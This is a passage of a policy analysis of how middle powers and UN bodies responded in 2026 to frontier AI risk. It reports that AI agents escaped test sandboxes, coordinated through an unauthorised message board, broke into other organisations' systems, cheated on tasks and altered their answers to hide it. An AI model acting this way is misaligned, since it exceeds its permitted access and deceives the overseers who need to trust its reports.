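At the same event, Balakrishnan gave the fullest account of frontier AI risk by any government in this group. He said that "loss of control is a very real risk" and that even an AI system's creator could not be sure of fully controlling its kill switch. He also feared that AI would make it easier for rogue actors to develop biological or chemical weapons. But he did not want to halt AI development, which he compared to driving a fast car that needs brakes, seat belts and rules of the road, according to Prokerala's *Singapore urges UN convention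 on AI risks* (2026).

Before the Hugging Face breach, in September 2025, he told the Security Council that an AI-related incident could easily lead states to misread each other and escalate. He said nobody could rule out a role for the Council in coordinating the response.

Singapore probably wants the United States and China to set compatible rules, because it is a small trading state that does business with both. It also has a record of leading UN negotiations. The Singaporean diplomat Tommy Koh presided over the last stage of the law of the sea talks, and Singapore chaired the UN's talks on cybersecurity until they ended in July 2025. Singapore would be a credible candidate to host or chair a new AI institution, but its government has not said that it wants either role.

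### Pakistan, Indonesia and South Korea emphasise access

Pakistan's foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, gave the most developed argument about the drawbacks of slowing frontier AI. He told the Security Council in September 2026 that if a few set the pace while restrictions held others back, existing divides would worsen and a safety agenda could become a strategy of technological exclusion. He said decisions about the risks of uncontrolled AI "cannot rest with a handful of companies or capitals".

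Dar said that humans must stay in control of how AI systems are structured and must be able to limit the speed and nature of their future capabilities. He also asked for confidence-building measures, which are practical steps to reduce mistrust between states, for foundational AI systems as well as military ones. According to Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026), he wanted the discussion to take place in UN forums open to every state. Pakistan could therefore accept a slowdown if all governments had a say in it. That condition would be difficult to meet, because the governments and companies able to slow frontier development are the "handful" he had in mind.

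Pakistan has gone further on military AI. In 2025 its defence minister, Khawaja Asif, said states should prohibit applications without meaningful human control, according to The Express Tribune's *Pakistan calls for UN-guided AI to ensure global stability*. He also mentioned the use of autonomous munitions in regional clashes, according to CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*.

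Pakistan's position on human control of nuclear weapons seems to have changed, though it may have accepted the principle all along and disliked other parts of the resolution on which it abstained. That General Assembly resolution, in December 2025, demanded human control of nuclear command systems. In November 2026 Pakistan's envoy told the Security Council that nuclear decisions must strictly remain under human control, according to Geo News' *At UNSC, Pakistan seeks AI guardrails to curb arms race* (2026).

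Rivalry with India probably explains much of Pakistan's position on military AI, since India has the larger economy and more money to spend on AI weapons. The government's statements suggest that its position on access is linked to China. Dar presented Pakistan as a founding member of China's World AI Cooperation Organization and called the initiative a concrete step towards AI "for good, and for all". Pakistan already depends on China for many of its weapons and much of its infrastructure, and it may expect Chinese AI on better terms than American companies would offer, though Dar did not say so.

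Indonesia made a similar argument in 2025 in more conciliatory language. Its foreign minister, Sugiono, told the Council that global governance must not limit access to AI and should help countries develop the technology. He asked for technology transfer, shared knowledge and equal access. He warned most strongly about AI in nuclear command and control, which he called a real and looming threat. He also said that states must never delegate the decision to use force to algorithms.

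Sugiono did not discuss biological misuse or the loss of control over civilian systems. Indonesia joined BRICS in 2025 but also wants American investment, and its large population makes it an attractive market for both sides. It probably wants to keep buying from both, which would explain why Sugiono did not criticise any supplier by name.

South Korea believes it can help provide access to AI. President Lee Jae Myung told the Assembly in September 2026 that AI would deepen inequality "unless we are properly prepared for it". He promised a global AI hub that would bring together international organisations, development banks, companies and universities to apply AI to climate change, health and food security, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). Jahangir and Hendrix report that he also proposed a "Global AI Universal Basic Society", in which people would benefit from AI in health care,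 social security, work, housing and culture.

A year earlier, Lee had spoken more about the dangers of AI. South Korea held the Security Council's presidency in September 2025 and made an open debate on AI its main event, according to Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The Stimson Center quotes Lee, who chaired the debate, as saying it was time "to explore new governance structures" for the threats posed by AI. The hub he later proposed is a development institution, and the published descriptions give it no power to test frontier models or investigate accidents.

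South Korea says in the proposal that it wants to host an institution, but its commercial interest is an inference. Korean companies make most of the advanced memory chips that AI processors use, so they would gain if more countries built AI systems and could lose sales if governments slowed the largest training projects. Seoul also relies on the United States for its defence, and a development hub is less likely to annoy Washington than a body that supervises American laboratories.

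### Japan and Argentina avoid binding rules

Japan refers to existing rules. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi highlighted the Hiroshima AI Process in her September 2026 Assembly speech. Japan launched the process with other governments in 2023, while it chaired the G7. The process produced guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. A reporting framework followed in February 2025, which companies use to describe how they carry out the code.

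The code deals more directly with frontier developers than the General Assembly's resolutions do. But companies choose whether to follow it, and they write the reports themselves. It gives UN officials and foreign regulators no power to inspect laboratories. A small group of mostly rich countries wrote the code, a pattern the Secretary-General's advisory body criticised in 2024. Japan responded in the 2025 Council debate by offering developing countries help with using AI and building its governance.

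Japan favours gradual work on military AI. Takeshi Akahori, a senior foreign ministry official, told the Council that states should seek a common understanding of what the technology can do and make "realistic and practical efforts" towards its responsible use, but he did not ask for a treaty.

Japan's position protects an instrument that it helped to write and that American companies can accept. Japan also depends on the United States for its security, so it has reason to avoid a UN negotiation that Washington opposes. These motives are inferences, but Japan has officially stated its wish to host an AI summit. Takaichi said that Japan intended to hold one "at the earliest opportunity".

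Argentina objects to regulation in principle. President Javier Milei told the Assembly on 23 September 2026 that giving governments control over AI innovation meant giving some people "the power to limit what everyone else can create". He promised to limit the liability of companies that operate with AI agents, to offer tax incentives, and not to regulate pre-emptively.

The word "pre-emptively" leaves room for rules after something has gone wrong. This approach is common for ordinary products, since courts and legislators can respond to the first injuries. It suits frontier AI less well, because the first serious failure could be very large. Limited liability would also weaken liability claims as an alternative to regulation, because people harmed by an AI agent could recover less from the company behind it.

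Milei was open about wanting to attract AI companies with tax incentives and limited liability. His closeness to the Trump administration probably also influences his position, but he is not simply following Washington, since Argentina dissociated itself from the Global Digital Compact in 2024, when the United States still supported it.

### The Gulf states want to host computing power

The UAE's assistant minister for advanced science and technology, Omran Sharaf, asked the Council in 2025 for strong guardrails, careful due diligence and firm international responses to "diversion, proliferation, and misuse". In export control, diversion means that a buyer passes restricted goods, such as advanced chips, to someone the seller did not approve.

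This is an unusual concern for a state that buys most of its advanced chips. The UAE probably raised it because its data centres need American processors, and American officials have worried that Chinese companies could gain access to those processors there. By asking for firm action against diversion, the UAE presents itself as a safe customer. This is an inference, since Sharaf did not mention chips or the United States. He did say that the UAE wants its AI industry to set an international benchmark and that countries need strategic partnerships, particularly those developing core technologies.

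Saudi Arabia's deputy minister said in the same debate that Humain, an AI company that the state's Public Investment Fund launched in May 2025, would help make the kingdom a global hub for AI infrastructure. He warned about companies developing technologies without binding regulatory frameworks, but the remedies he described were mainly national laws, governance programmes and training.

Saudi Arabia's record on military AI is less consistent. Digital Watch's *The 80th session of the UN General Assembly (UNGA 80)*, a summary written with the help of software, reports that the kingdom told the Assembly in September 2025 that military AI and autonomous weapons require international laws. In December it abstained on the resolutions on military AI and autonomous weapons. It may favour such laws in general but dislike those two texts.

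In 2026 Saudi Arabia spoke for the Arab Group when the Scientific Panel's co-chairs addressed the General Assembly. The group wanted ethical frameworks that protect privacy and human rights and take account of cultural particularities. It named disinformation, deepfakes and cyberattacks as the risks to address, according to the Saudi newspaper Okaz. Because Saudi Arabia was speaking for the group, the statement is weaker evidence of its own priorities than the speech about Humain.

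A country that hosts large data centres would have practical power under an agreement on frontier AI, since it could be asked to report who is training which models on its territory. Neither Gulf state has said whether it would accept that duty. Both probably prefer rules that reassure American suppliers and leave decisions about the data centres to their own governments.

### Mexico, Canada and Australia stress human control and international law

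Mexico was the most critical of the phrase "responsible use", which many governments apply to military AI. Its deputy foreign minister, Enrique Ochoa, told the Council in 2025 that the phrase was not enough without content that guarantees respect for international law. He asked how anyone could use AI responsibly in war when its behaviour was still hard to predict. He wanted human oversight and legal reviews before armed forces put AI into weapons. The first additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions already requires legal reviews of new weapons. He also asked the Council not to duplicate the work of other forums.

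Mexico's interest is easier to identify in military AI than in commercial AI. It has no nuclear weapons and has campaigned against them since the 1960s, when it led negotiations for the treaty that made Latin America a nuclear-free zone. It would therefore give up little under strict rules on military AI. Rules for American developers could be more awkward for Mexico, because the United States buys most of its exports. This may help explain why Ochoa's speech did not discuss those developers, although the debate's focus on security is a simpler explanation.

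Canada wanted the Council to confirm that international law applies to AI and to adapt the principles of the UN Charter to the digital world. The results of this work could then guide the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. Canada's representative warned of a "race to the bottom" in which states give up cooperation for domination. Canada has signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, which binds the states that ratify it and is open to countries outside Europe. It has thus accepted the idea of an AI treaty, but its speech did not propose one at the UN.

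Canada has good reason to value international law because it borders a much stronger country, and it has a large AI research community with an interest in safety. Canadian officials did not cite either as a reason.

Australia's foreign minister, Penny Wong, said that human judgement and conscience had so far restrained nuclear war and that AI has neither. She also described a collapse of truth, in which people can hardly tell fabricated content from real material. She asked for standards to make AI safe, secure, responsible and ethical, but did not say who should write them or whether they should bind companies.

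Wong also used the speech to promote Australia's candidacy for a Council seat in 2029–30 and its help with digital infrastructure in its region. A candidate needs the votes of two-thirds of the Assembly, which may explain why she chose themes that few governments would oppose. Australia's alliance with the United States may also explain why she left American companies out.

### The twelve states on four questions

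The table records what the twelve governments have said in UN bodies. "Silent" means that a government's available statements do not address the question, not that the government is opposed. The table leaves out the Call for Control, which Türkiye, Canada and Australia signed outside UN negotiations, so it understates what those three states are prepared to support.

None of the twelve middle powers named a capability that developers should not build. Guatemala, a much smaller state, did so in the 2025 debate, when its foreign minister suggested that the Council consider red lines for AI that improves itself, copies itself without human help or assists in making weapons of mass destruction. The format of the debate alone therefore cannot explain why the middle powers named no such limits.

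Several governments asked for equal or universal access to AI, but none described a mechanism that would oblige a company or government to supply a model, chips or computing power.

| State | Binding instrument | New institution | Limits on frontier development | Guaranteed access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Türkiye | Yes, an international AI convention | Silent | Silent | Wants shared benefits |
| Singapore | Yes, a framework convention on AI safety | Possibly | Against a halt, for common testing standards | Silent |
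| Pakistan | Wants regulation, and a ban on military AI without human control | Supports China's organisation, outside the UN | Open to pacing if a few do not set the pace | Wants equitable access |
| Indonesia | Wants inclusive rules, form not specified | Silent | Silent | Wants equal access |
| South Korea | Silent | Yes, a global AI hub for development | Silent | Wants basic benefits for every country |
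| Japan | Silent, points to a voluntary code | Silent | Voluntary code for developers | Offers capacity-building |
| Argentina | Against pre-emptive regulation | Silent | Against | Silent |
| UAE | Wants guardrails, form not specified | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Saudi Arabia | For military AI | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Mexico | Wants existing law applied to military AI | Silent | Silent | Silent |
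| Canada | Signed a Council of Europe treaty, silent on a UN one | Silent | Silent | Wants smaller digital divides |
| Australia | Wants rules and standards, form not specified | Silent | Silent | Offers capacity-building in its region |

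## Frontier AI risk at the United Nations in September 2026

By September 2026, when leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly, AI agents had several times escaped company tests and entered other organisations' computer systems. The best-documented case is the July attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents escaped their sandboxes, closed environments for testing software, and coordinated through an unauthorised message board, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days.

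OpenAI has confirmed that its agents were also involved in a May incident at RubyGems, a shared code library. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached outside systems during similar tests. On 23 September Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health statistics database in June. None of the leading frontier developers is Australian, so the case showed other middle powers that a foreign company's agents could reach their government records.

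Some of the pressure to slow down came from inside the industry. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown in September. Axios reported in December 2026 (*AI leaders beg*) that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had supported his call.

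Days before the session opened, UN Secretary-General António Guterres named runaway AI as one of "three existential threats", along with the climate crisis and deepening inequality. On 21 September the Scientific Panel warned that current safeguards were "unravelling", and the next day Guterres asked for "responsible pacing" of AI in his farewell address. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026), a summary of the week, quotes both the panel's warning and the address. Anthony Aguirre runs the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for much stricter control of AI than most governments have proposed.

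### The Security Council briefing of 23 September

France held the Council's presidency, which rotates monthly, and its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired the meeting. The Council had discussed AI several times since 2023, but this was its first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable systems. Many governments outside the Council had spoken at the open debate in September 2025, but France chose to hold a briefing, where usually only the fifteen Council members and invited experts speak. Brazil, India and South Africa did not have Council seats in 2026, which is one reason their views on frontier AI have to come from other records.

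To justify bringing AI to the Security Council, France argued that AI makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain. Brazil had told the Council in 2023 that it was too early to treat AI mainly as a security matter. France's argument is a fair answer to that objection for deliberate misuse, but it covers loss of control less well. In the Hugging Face incident, nobody set out to attack the company, and the agents were not giving expertise to a hostile person. In 2025, Singapore made a better argument for Council involvement in such cases, which was that an AI incident could lead states to misread each other.

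Yoshua Bengio, the Panel's co-chair, made the most demanding proposals. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, he said that the agents had escaped to cheat on their assigned tasks and had then altered their answers to hide it. He named three global threats: catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control. He wanted governments to license frontier AI as they license medicine, aviation and nuclear energy, and to require liability insurance. Developers would have to show independent experts that a system was safe both to train and to deploy.

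He also rejected the companies' explanation that competition forces them to keep going. "They've told us they would slow down if they could," he said. "They can." But he added that governments should not count on the companies to slow down.

Bengio's role on the Panel makes the speech awkward as well as useful. The Panel is not allowed to recommend policies, a limit that India insisted on in June. Bengio did not mention the Panel in his speech, but diplomats still heard policy proposals from its co-chair. A government that dislikes the Panel's findings could cite the speech as evidence that the Panel's leadership has already chosen a policy.

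The three company heads asked for less. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Altman said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they could align them, monitor them and keep them safe. He wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, a fast system for reporting and classifying incidents, and secure channels through which governments, technical experts and operators of critical infrastructure could warn each other of new threats.

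Amodei proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already prohibits those weapons however they are made, so states would give up little by agreeing. But the convention has no inspectors, so his second proposal matters more. He wanted evaluation and verification systems that would let states assess frontier models and check whether others were keeping their commitments. He also asked for common tests for misuse and loss of control, and a system for notifying governments of incidents significant to global security.

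Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, disagreed with much of the week's mood. He thought the greatest danger was the "asymmetry of powerful AI" between attackers and defenders, and between a few companies or countries and everyone else. He warned against science-fiction imagery and wanted wider use of open-source tools. Hugging Face hosts open models and would gain from this, but its own experience also supported his argument. Reuters' *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful* (2026) reports that the company had used a Chinese model to defend itself against OpenAI's agents because the model had fewer restrictions than comparable American tools.

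That example is difficult for supporters of strict control because safeguards that stop a model from helping an attacker can also stop it from helping a defender. Most middle powers would be defending themselves with models built elsewhere. The example does not justify making every capable model open, since the next attacker could download the same model.

All four speakers wanted better reporting of AI incidents, but they meant different things by it. Bengio wanted developers to report every security incident under a common definition. Amodei's notification system would cover only the gravest incidents. Delangue suggested requiring companies to share full agent traces, which are step-by-step records of what an agent did. Outside engineers could learn much more from a trace than from a notification, but a trace might also expose unfixed weaknesses in the victim's network.

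### How Council members replied

For the United States, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that worries about control did not justify pausing AI development or constraining it with a new global governance structure, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). He warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". President Donald Trump had called AI oversight a "globalist scheme" the day before (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*).

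The summer's breaches had evidently not changed the American position, and neither had two of the leading American developers by asking the Council for common standards. Kratsios had told the Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI", as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*.

Kratsios also told allies and partners that Washington wanted them "to share in the benefits of this technology". This offered middle powers access without shared control. Governments had some reason to question the offer's reliability, because Washington had restricted access to Anthropic's models three months earlier.

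China also addressed other members' worries about access. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, said that every country should be able to choose its own AI technology. He warned against forming cliques that force others to take sides and, without naming any powers, against seeking "digital hegemony". He asked governments instead to promote open-source models, the form in which China's leading developers release much of their work. China is not opposed to international oversight within the UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026).

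Fu's speech was much closer in tone than the American speech to what Brazil, India and Indonesia say at the UN. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" even with the position of China's leader, Xi Jinping. But the published accounts of Fu's speech do not mention any duty that Chinese laboratories would accept, such as outside testing or incident reports. Supporting UN oversight commits China to little until somebody proposes what the UN would oversee.

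Russia wanted people to keep control of AI, but with each state setting its own controls. Its deputy ambassador said that international talks must be intergovernmental and based on consensus, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report on the meeting. Russia and the United States reached similar conclusions about international controls, the United States because it objects to regulation that might slow its companies, and Russia because it objects to outsiders deciding what happens inside its borders.

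Britain and France supported common rules for AI. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said of the companies' warnings, "We cannot ignore them because they are right." He promised to put control of AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 and to seek a single set of global safety standards. Barrot urged governments to write rules together within the UN and create a global mechanism for governing AI.

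Press reports focused on the permanent members, so the replies of the ten elected members are harder to trace. Pakistan's foreign minister warned at the meeting that a safety agenda could become technological exclusion. Liberia's ambassador, Lewis G. Brown II, said during the week that "today's hesitation" must not become tomorrow's catastrophe. Three other elected members, Bahrain, Denmark and Latvia, had signed the Call for Control two days before the meeting. Colombia, DR Congo, Greece, Panama and Somalia had not signed it, nor had any of the five permanent members.

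### What the Call for Control proposes

The signatories addressed the first clause to companies, the second to governments and regional organisations, and the third to UN member states. The President of Finland published the full text, which fits on one page.

In the first clause, the signatories asked companies to develop transparent safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and to give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks. This is stronger than the General Assembly's 2024 resolution, which only encouraged testing. But only governments can make testing mandatory for all companies, and the signatories did not explicitly ask any government to pass a law.

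The word "pre-deployment" also leaves a gap. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so a rule that applied only when a company released a model would not have stopped them. Independent evaluators might have noticed the weak sandboxes if they had worked inside the laboratory early enough. Bengio's proposal addresses the gap more directly because it would require developers to prove safety before training.

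The second clause combines safety with help for poorer countries. Governments would coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and ensure that countries in every region have access to "scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation". The signatories did not define a serious incident, say who would receive the reports, or set a deadline for sending them. But they revived the advisory body's idea of sharing incident reports, which was left out of the Global Digital Compact.

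Access to evaluation could matter more to a country like Kenya than a copy of every incident report. A government that cannot test a foreign model has to rely on what the developer or a bigger country tells it. An evaluation centre it trusted would give it an independent opinion, though the clause does not specify who would pay for one.

The third clause contains the most ambitious idea, but its verb, "explore", is the weakest. The signatories asked UN member states to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that would be able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds.

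Each of these functions is narrower than it may seem. To "enable" verification could mean sending inspectors or publishing methods that national agencies use. An institution that only convenes states cannot make a developer stop. The text does not specify the thresholds, and choosing them would be a large part of any negotiation. A threshold based on computing power is easy to measure but may miss a small, dangerous model. One based on what a model can do is more relevant, but it depends on tests that governments have not agreed on.

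Still, the clause reopened the question of whether to create a new agency, which the advisory body had set aside in 2024. By September 2026, twenty governments thought the idea at least deserved study.

The Call's signatories did not propose a pause, a licensing system or any limit on who may build advanced models. Aguirre, a campaigner, thought the week's calls needed "practical solutions" behind them. He asked every country to adopt licensing, criminal liability for executives, and a halt to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves or their successors. His disappointment is some evidence that such different governments could sign the Call because it did not require them to decide whether anyone should slow down.

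The signatories said that tighter control must come "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI". This was probably important to the signatories from outside the rich world. The signatories promised not to widen the gap but did not commit to closing it. "Benefits" is also vaguer than "models" or "computing power", so a government could claim to have kept the promise if farmers and hospitals abroad could use a chatbot, even if no engineer in those countries could build or alter one.

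### The signatories and the absentees

The 22 names on the launch list represent 20 states and the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the Commission. Aguirre counted 22 countries, and Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, so figures in press reports need checking against the list.

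| Region | On the launch list of 21 September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Europe | Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, Netherlands, Norway, Spain, and the European Commission |
| Middle East, with Türkiye | Bahrain, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates |
| Asia and the Pacific | Australia, Kazakhstan, Singapore |
| Africa | Kenya, South Africa |
| North America | Canada |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | None |

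Eleven of the twenty states are European, but the other nine make it hard to dismiss the Call as purely Western. They include two BRICS members, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and Kazakhstan, a BRICS partner country and an ally of Russia. South Africa had proposed similar safeguards to BRICS a week earlier. By signing, the UAE went further than it had in the Council a year earlier, when it asked for "guardrails" without saying what form they should take. The foreign ministers of the UAE, Türkiye and Bahrain signed for their countries, and heads of state or government signed for the others.

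By 20 November, the UN envoy Amandeep Singh Gill had counted 32 states, 12 more than at the launch, but he did not name the new ones.

The most prominent governments that did not sign at the launch were the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India. Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Korea, Saudi Arabia and Nigeria did not sign either. No Latin American government signed, so Brazil, Mexico and Argentina were also absent. Only eight of the European Union's 27 members signed individually.

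A country's absence from the list did not necessarily mean rejection. France, the clearest example, chaired the Council meeting on frontier risk two days after the launch and asked for a global mechanism to govern AI. The same week, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he wanted to broker a global agreement during the G20 presidency. Both governments had their own initiatives to promote, which may be why they were not on the list.

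Pakistan did not sign, but Jahangir and Hendrix report that it backed calls to pace frontier AI. This went further than the signatories, who did not ask for a slower pace.

Statements by Trump and Kratsios show that the American absence amounts to opposition. Kratsios rejected new global governance structures two days after the signatories suggested studying one. Russia's insistence on national decisions is also hard to reconcile with the third clause, though not necessarily with the first two.

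Brazil and India fit neither the French nor the American position. In September, neither took a leading part in international efforts on frontier safety, as France did, and neither publicly rejected testing, incident reporting or a new institution. Lula asked the Assembly to regulate AI, and Jaishankar defended each nation's right to shape its own ecosystem. Both statements are consistent with either signing or not signing the Call. Brazil and India had endorsed tougher language about catastrophic harm at Bletchley in 2023, so their absence from the first signatories suggests at most that joining on the first day was not a priority.

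### The American-Chinese deal and the Paris declaration

The United States rejected global governance but was willing to deal directly with China. Trump was due to meet Xi in New York within days of the Council session. The Center on International Cooperation lists "a narrow US–China deal on AI incidents" among the week's developments, along with coalitions of like-minded states and the UN's own processes. It suggests that the three might eventually come together in the UN.

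A deal about incidents is easier to make than a deal about models because neither country has to stop building anything, and each has an interest in not mistaking a runaway agent from the other's laboratory for a deliberate attack. Incidents were also the one subject on which all four speakers in the Council had agreed. The two governments were able to do this bilaterally while Washington rejected "global governance", which indicates that the American objection is partly to the UN as a forum and not to every form of international cooperation on AI safety.

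Australia learned in 2026 that an agent could enter a third country's systems. The deal has a weakness for middle powers because a channel between two capitals helps a third country only if one of them passes the warning on. The Call's second clause would involve more governments, but neither the United States nor China had signed the Call at its launch. A reporting system that combined the deal with that clause would need the two rivals to cooperate and the wider group to join.

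France's own text, the Paris declaration, came on 9 November. According to *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026), the declaration's signatories promised to check the strongest models for dangerous capabilities and to pass on warnings when something serious goes wrong. Finland, which had led the Call seven weeks earlier, also joined, with President Alexander Stubb taking part by video. Its decision shows that a government need not see the two initiatives as rivals. By late November, 17 states and 10 AI developers had endorsed the declaration.

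The Paris declaration differs from the Call mainly in that developers took part. The Call was a request from governments to companies, and no company was on its launch list. In Paris, some of the organisations that would have to run the tests promised to do so. This makes the pledge more likely to affect what happens inside their laboratories, but it is voluntary, so they can withdraw, and it does not cover companies that stayed away. Fewer states backed the Paris declaration, 17 against the 32 that Gill counted for the Call.

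### The 128 speeches that mentioned AI

In the Assembly's general debate, 128 of 194 statements mentioned AI, up from five in September 2022. Some of the increase reflects the comparison year rather than alarm about frontier models. The 2022 debate took place two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when few foreign ministries had any reason to discuss general-purpose AI. Most speeches since then would probably have mentioned AI even if no AI agent had ever escaped a test.

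The count also adds opposing views together. Erdoğan asked for a binding convention, Javier Milei of Argentina defended AI companies against regulation, and Nigeria refused to surrender to "paranoia". Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, warned that machines might soon make decisions on the battlefield, a military question that the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue are not allowed to discuss.

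According to the UN's summary, the most prominent questions were control, accountability and equitable access. Only the first is chiefly about safety, and even "control" can refer to weapons, companies or national sovereignty. Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026), a Reuters report from the week after the main speeches, is about who writes the rules. The 128 include any government that asked for a larger say in those rules, whether or not it mentioned any danger from frontier AI.

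The figure shows that AI has become a normal subject for heads of state and that most delegations would now listen to a proposal on it. Finding out how many of the 128 were worried about biological misuse, cyberattacks or loss of control would require reading the speeches and sorting them by the risks they mention.

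## How middle powers could block an agreement on frontier AI

Hardly any government that raised AI in September 2026 threatened to block anything. These governments' votes and cooperation would still matter if UN members began negotiating on testing, incident reporting or a new institution for frontier AI. The number of governments needed to block a text depends on the body negotiating it, and in some bodies a single government can do so.

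### What a single objection can do

Any delegation in the General Assembly can prevent consensus by asking for a recorded vote, but the text can still pass. When the United States called for a vote on the Scientific Panel's members in February 2026, it lost 117 to 2.

A lone objector has more influence before the vote, because sponsors who want unanimity may cut a passage to avoid a public split. How much they cut depends on how much they want unanimity and who is objecting. When India and five other states objected to the draft Global Digital Compact in August 2024, the co-facilitators changed only one paragraph. Objectors may have a better chance at the second Global Dialogue in May 2027, because its co-chairs have to look for "common understandings", which would be hard to claim if a country as large as India or Brazil rejected them. Either government could probably keep frontier AI off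 the list of priorities.

Some negotiating bodies require consensus, which gives every member a veto, but others do not. The UN committee that wrote the 2024 cybercrime convention could decide by a two-thirds majority, and Iran lost the votes it forced on several human rights provisions. A middle power that wanted to be able to block an AI treaty would therefore do best to push for a consensus rule at the start. The General Assembly would probably set the voting rule by ordinary resolution, which no state can veto.

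### The blocking arithmetic in the General Assembly

According to the United Nations' *Rules of Procedure*, the Assembly decides ordinary questions by a majority of members "present and voting", and abstentions do not count as votes. If all 193 members vote yes or no, 97 votes are enough to pass or defeat a resolution. Opponents could also try to block a decision by staying away, because a majority of members must be present, but that would require 97 absences.

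Under the UN Charter, "important questions", including the budget and recommendations on international peace and security, need a two-thirds majority (United Nations' *Chapter IV*). If all 193 member states vote, a text needs 129 votes, so 65 opponents can defeat it.

An agreement on frontier AI could face the two-thirds threshold because of its budget. The Assembly could create a new institution with 97 votes, but 65 members could then block its funding. The subject could also trigger the threshold. France argued in the Security Council that frontier AI is a matter of international security, and opponents in the Assembly could use the same argument to demand a two-thirds vote. The governments that most stress the danger could therefore make their own text harder to pass.

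Members sometimes dispute which voting threshold applies. From 1961 the Assembly treated any change in who held China's seat as an important question, which required a two-thirds majority. In 1970 a majority voted to give the seat to the government in Beijing, but the 51 to 49 vote fell short of two-thirds. A year later the Assembly voted 59 to 55 against requiring two-thirds again, and Beijing got the seat.

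A delegation that opposes part of a text can ask for a separate vote on that paragraph. If the text concerns an important question, the paragraph needs a two-thirds majority, as the whole text does. Unless a majority refused to divide the text, 65 members could remove a testing requirement and let the rest pass.

The table shows how many votes the main groups could cast if every member voted the same way.

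| Group | Votes | Against the 65 needed to block |
|---|---|---|
| Group of 77, counting China | 133 | Enough, with half the group to spare |
| African Group | 54 | 11 short |
| African Group and the Arab states of Asia | 65 | Exactly enough |
| African Group and Latin America and the Caribbean | 87 | Enough |
| OECD and European Union members together | About 43 | About 22 short |
| BRICS members and partner countries | About 20 | About 45 short |

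The Group of 77 has 134 members, all of which can vote in the UN General Assembly except Palestine, an observer. The 133 voting members could by themselves provide the two-thirds majority needed on important questions. But they have not voted as a bloc on AI, and they split over Russia's draft.

A united African Group could often block a budget or a security text without help. Such texts are important questions, which fail if the yes votes are fewer than twice the no votes, so the group's 54 noes would defeat any text with 107 yes votes or fewer. That could happen if at least 32 of the other 139 members abstained or stayed away, and absences on that scale are common. When the Assembly appointed the Panel's members, only 119 states voted yes or no. At that turnout, 40 noes would defeat a text on an important question. Uniting the group would be harder, because South Africa and Kenya signed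 the Call for Control and Nigeria dismissed much of the alarm about AI as "paranoia".

Russia's AI draft passed in the Second Committee by 79 votes to 57 because the committee decides by simple majority. Under a two-thirds rule, the sponsors would have needed 114 yes votes to overcome the 57 against.

### Seven votes in the Security Council

A Security Council resolution needs nine of fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member. If seven members vote no or abstain, at most eight votes are left and the text fails, even if all five permanent members support it.

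In December 2014 a draft Security Council resolution that set a deadline for a peace agreement between Israel and the Palestinians received eight votes, one short of the nine it needed. Its sponsors had counted on Nigeria, which abstained. The United States voted against the draft, but its vote did not count as a veto because the draft lacked the nine votes.

Seven of the Security Council's ten elected members in 2026 belong to the Group of 77: Bahrain, Colombia, DR Congo, Liberia, Pakistan, Panama and Somalia. That is exactly enough to block a resolution by withholding their votes. They seem unlikely to all do so on frontier AI, since Bahrain signed the Call for Control and Liberia's ambassador warned against hesitation. Three of the seven also leave the Council at the end of December.

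Seven members could also keep a subject off the Council's agenda, because adding one is a procedural decision, which needs nine votes and cannot be vetoed. Brazil, which thought it premature in 2023 to treat AI mainly as a security matter, could keep an AI item off the agenda this way if it returned to the Council and six other members agreed.

### The nuclear test ban of 1996

A treaty can win an overwhelming vote and still never take effect if its terms require certain states to ratify it first. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is the best-known case, and India tried to stop it at every stage.

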